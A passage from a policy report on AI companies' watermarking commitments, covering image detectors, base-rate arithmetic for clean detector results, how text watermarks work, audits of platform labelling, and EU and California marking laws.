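Commitments should precisely define the goal and the evidence that would show a company has reached it. Commitment 5, for example, could replace "robust" with a minimum detection rate after specified alterations, at a specified false positive rate. Companies would lose some flexibility, but scorers would have much less room to disagree.

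Commitments should also fit the company or its role in the supply chain. The researchers cite the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations because they run different platforms. Under this approach, a company that makes only text models would not promise to watermark images, so it would not need a default pass.

Finally, the public should be able to verify what companies have done. The researchers suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report that lists the actions they took for each part and, ideally, says whether they would have taken them anyway. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments to its actions, but note that such a page does not prove the actions were sufficient. For future election accords, the Brennan Center goes further and proposes independent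 audits, which signatories would pay for through a common fund. An audit seems necessary for watermarks, since a company can list its detectors in a report without revealing how often they fail.

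## Testing whether people can tell what is AI-generated

Both Heikkilä and Wang et al. credited companies with building watermarks and detectors, but the aim of commitment 5 was for people to know when AI had made something. People can find out by checking a picture or a passage of text. Most never do, so they depend on the platform to add a label. By late 2026 there was evidence on both checking and labeling, some of it from outsiders who had uploaded files and counted the results.

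### A detector for several companies' marks

In July 2024 each company's detector looked only for that company's own output. In May 2025 Google launched SynthID Detector, a website that checks images, video and audio for the SynthID watermark. At first only selected journalists, media professionals and researchers could use it, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). A year later OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images alongside C2PA metadata. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced the public version of Google's site on 7 October 2026.

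The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Google says Apple will follow "soon". In May, Google also named the voice company ElevenLabs as an adopter, but it is not among the four companies on the site's front page.

Google's cross-model detection site is a real improvement for someone with a suspicious picture. Simons (2026) points out in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Google's Gemini app and OpenAI's page previously each found only their own company's marks, so people had to guess the source of a picture before they could check it. Users still need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Google also sets daily limits and bans automated bulk checks, so the site suits a person checking one picture better than a platform checking millions.

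If the site returns "Watermark detected", an AI model that uses SynthID probably generated or edited the file, so a real photograph that someone retouched with Google's AI could get this result. "Watermark not detected" means only that the detector found no clear signal. As with OpenAI's page, this does not rule out AI.

Detecting the other signatories' marks requires other tools. Anthropic attaches C2PA metadata to files that Claude creates and offers a free checker, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Amazon built a detector for its Titan watermark in 2024, and Microsoft relied on C2PA metadata. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft is among the site's partners.

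The evidence conflicts on whether Meta adds C2PA metadata, also called Content Credentials, to AI-generated content. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, reported in March 2026 that Meta did not seem to add it to images and videos from meta.ai. That August, InfoQ (2026) listed C2PA metadata among Meta's measures. Meta may have started adding it between the two reports, or InfoQ may have described Meta's policy without testing files.

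Any software that supports C2PA can read metadata from all of these companies, so in a sense people already had a shared way to check files in 2024. But metadata is easy to lose, and only a few companies use the more durable SynthID.

In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven seemed to have none. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator. The public SynthID site opened after this test, so the situation has probably improved a little.

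### How much a clean result tells you

Google has published no accuracy figures for the public site. But its earlier results for the partner version, 99.72% detection at a 0.1% false positive rate, show that accuracy is no longer the main problem.

Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 images. AI made 2,000 of them, and 1,000 of those carry a mark that the detector can read. These numbers are invented.

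- The detector finds about 997 of the 1,000 marked images.
- It also flags 0.1% of the 9,000 unmarked images, which is 9 false alarms.
- It therefore flags about 1,006 images in total. More than 99% of them are AI-made.
- It leaves about 8,994 images unflagged. About 1,002 of these are AI-made, because the detector missed 3 marked images and nearly all of the 1,000 unmarked ones.

So about 11% of the images with a clean result are still AI-made, down from 20% of the images the newsroom started with. A clean result is little reason to trust a picture. The table shows what would help.

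| Case | Images flagged | AI-made share of unflagged images |
|---|---|---|
| Half of AI images marked, partner version's accuracy | 1,006 | 11.1% |
| Half of AI images marked, perfect detector | 1,000 | 11.1% |
| 90% of AI images marked, partner version's accuracy | 1,803 | 2.5% |

Marking more of the images would change the clean results far more than perfecting the detector, which would make almost no difference. The pictures that matter most are probably the least likely to be marked, because someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no mark.

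### How a text watermark works

Only the fact sheet's version of the promise covers text, but people want to know about essays and articles as much as pictures. Text has no pixels to adjust, so the watermark has to be in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the idea behind its own system, a version of Google's SynthID-Text:

1. The model gives each possible next word a probability. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" are likely.
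2. Normally a random number settles the choice. With a watermark, the software combines a secret key with the last few words to produce numbers that look random, and uses these to score the candidates.
3. SynthID-Text draws candidates according to the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. Each round uses a different scoring function, and the winner becomes the next word.
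4. The scores change with the preceding words, so "grey" may win in one sentence and "overcast" in the next. A reader notices nothing.
5. A detector with the same key recomputes the scores for the finished text and tests whether they are higher than chance would produce.

A simplified version shows why length matters. Let the key give every word a score of 0 or 1, and let $S$ be the total for a passage of $T$ words. Unmarked text should score about $T/2$, so the detector can measure how far above that a passage lies:

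$$z=\frac{S-T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}.$$

If the watermark raises the share of ones from 50% to 60% (again an invented figure), a marked passage of 50 words scores about 30, giving $z\approx1.4$. Unmarked text would score at least that high by chance about one time in ten. A marked passage of 200 words scores about 120, giving $z\approx2.8$, which unmarked text would reach by chance only about three times in 1,000.

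Factual text is harder to watermark because the model has less choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica". Nearly every candidate in the tournament is that word, so the watermark can barely affect which word is chosen. Much computer code has the same problem.

Replacing a word also affects the scores of the words that follow, because each score depends on the preceding words too. If a score uses a word and the four before it, replacing a random quarter of the words leaves only about $0.75^5$, or 24%, of the scores unchanged.

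OpenAI's results for its own watermark, textGrain, show the same weaknesses. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics. A student could replace a quarter of the words in a 400-token passage with synonyms in a few minutes, and doing so cut detection from 92% to 17% in another of OpenAI's tests, described in ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026).

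In the main published test of SynthID-Text, Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers across nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Rijo. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make the writing worse, but the test didn't measure whether a teacher or an editor could find the watermark after someone has edited the text.

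### Who marks text, and who can check it

In the summer of 2024, Google was already watermarking text in its Gemini app, while OpenAI was holding its text watermark back, citing workarounds and the risk of stigma. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, added a commercial reason for holding back a system that had been ready for about a year: some ChatGPT users had said they would use the product less if it marked their text.

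OpenAI changed course because of European law. On 5 October 2026, it said in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that it would mark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers using its API can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Anthropic, which had no watermarking tool in July 2024, now marks text from supported Claude models worldwide, including text generated through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

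More text carries a watermark than in 2024, but most people still can't check for one. OpenAI gives its text detector only to researchers and expert organisations it approves, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, journalists and educational organisations. This caution is understandable, because at a 1% false positive rate, a university that checked 10,000 essays by students who had never used AI would wrongly flag about 100 of them.

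A watermark does little to help readers know what AI wrote if they can't check it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to work at OpenAI, proposed this kind of watermark in 2022. Byrne (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, that Aaronson is "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detection tools.

Public access alone would not solve the problem, because each company has its own key. Anthropic's detector can't recognise another company's text, even if that company uses the same method. *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) gives the example of 100 companies that run the same open model and mark its output with separate keys. A reader might then have to try 100 detectors. The public SynthID site accepts only images, video and audio, so it can't check text.

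A positive detector result can also mislead. Stan (2026) objects in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the watermark applies to text that Claude only proofread. Anthropic answers that a few corrections will often be too little for the detector to find. After heavy editing, though, the detector can't tell whether Claude wrote the text or revised a person's draft.

### Labels on social platforms

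People scrolling through a feed won't upload each picture to a detector, so they need the platform to read the mark and show a label. Meta promised in February 2024 to do this for AI images, and LinkedIn made a similar pledge that May. Nobody had measured the results by July 2024, so the audits that followed have no earlier figure for comparison.

In October 2025, Indicator ran what it called the first audit of how platforms label AI content. Over three weeks, it posted AI-generated images and videos on five platforms and counted the labels. That month, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) described a smaller test using a video made with OpenAI's Sora. Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with files made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

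| Audit | Material | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 posts, or 33% |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | One platform, YouTube |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 files on the same five platforms as in October | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images |

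The Washington Post's test shows most clearly where the system fails. Before uploading the video, its reporters confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials identifying it as AI-generated and naming OpenAI. All eight platforms removed this record. YouTube added a notice that labeled the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI, but viewers had to click on the video's description to see it. Almost no viewer would have known that AI had made the video, even though OpenAI had marked it as promised. OpenAI was also partly at fault, because a version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor the metadata.

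Labelling improved between Indicator's two audits, except on Instagram. IPTC, the news media standards body, noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the OpenAI images and videos in the March audit. The technology can work when the platform reads the marks that the generator adds.

Commitment 5 did not require anyone to label posts on social media. But three of the signatories own platforms in these audits: Meta (Instagram), Google (YouTube) and Microsoft (LinkedIn). In October 2025 Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, which is hard to blame on a lack of cooperation between companies.

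The percentages depend on which tools and devices the testers chose, so they do not measure the share of all AI content that is labelled. AI Forensics, a research group, came closer to measuring this by examining posts that appeared in search results. TikTok had labelled about half of the posts with AI imagery. Instagram had labelled 23%, but that was only 3 of 13 posts.

Better labelling would probably help people tell what is AI-generated. The Washington Post cites research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, who found that labels were effective at informing people that content was fake.

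### Marking as a legal duty

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that its March audit confirmed that the tested companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Harris has an obvious interest in the case for regulation, but the history of text watermarks supports it. OpenAI had a text watermark but did not announce its release until the EU made marking text compulsory.

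Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems entering the EU market from that date. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) explains that providers of older systems had until 2 December. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* reports that, under the European Commission's guidance, content from before 2 August needs no mark.

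The methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. The word "robust" also caused problems in commitment 5, but a voluntary code of practice adopted on 10 June 2026 now sets out measures that companies can take. Verfassungsblog (2026) explained in July that companies following the code would be presumed compliant if the Commission approved it.

California's AI Transparency Act, which also took effect on 2 August 2026, requires AI providers with at least a million users to offer a public detector for their own content. Indicator found that seven of 13 companies seemed to have no such tool, which suggests that a legal deadline does not guarantee compliance either.

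Whether these laws have ended the promise depends on which governments' regulations its expiry clause covers. The new laws cover the two most concrete duties, marking content and providing a way to detect it, and the EU's rules also cover text. If European and Californian laws count, the companies could reasonably argue that the promise ended in August 2026. If only a federal US law counts, the promise is still in force, because Congress has not passed one on marking AI content.

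The laws also leave gaps for readers. The EU's marking duty requires machine-readable signals, and Ball points out that a company can comply fully while a person who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the separate duty to tell readers about AI-generated text generally applies only to published text that informs the public on certain topics of public interest, and not if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

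Outside the places with such laws, people still depend on what companies choose to do. Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region, and it says it will keep evaluating other approaches. OpenAI can limit its watermark by region, so ChatGPT marks eligible text by default in Paris but not in Chicago.
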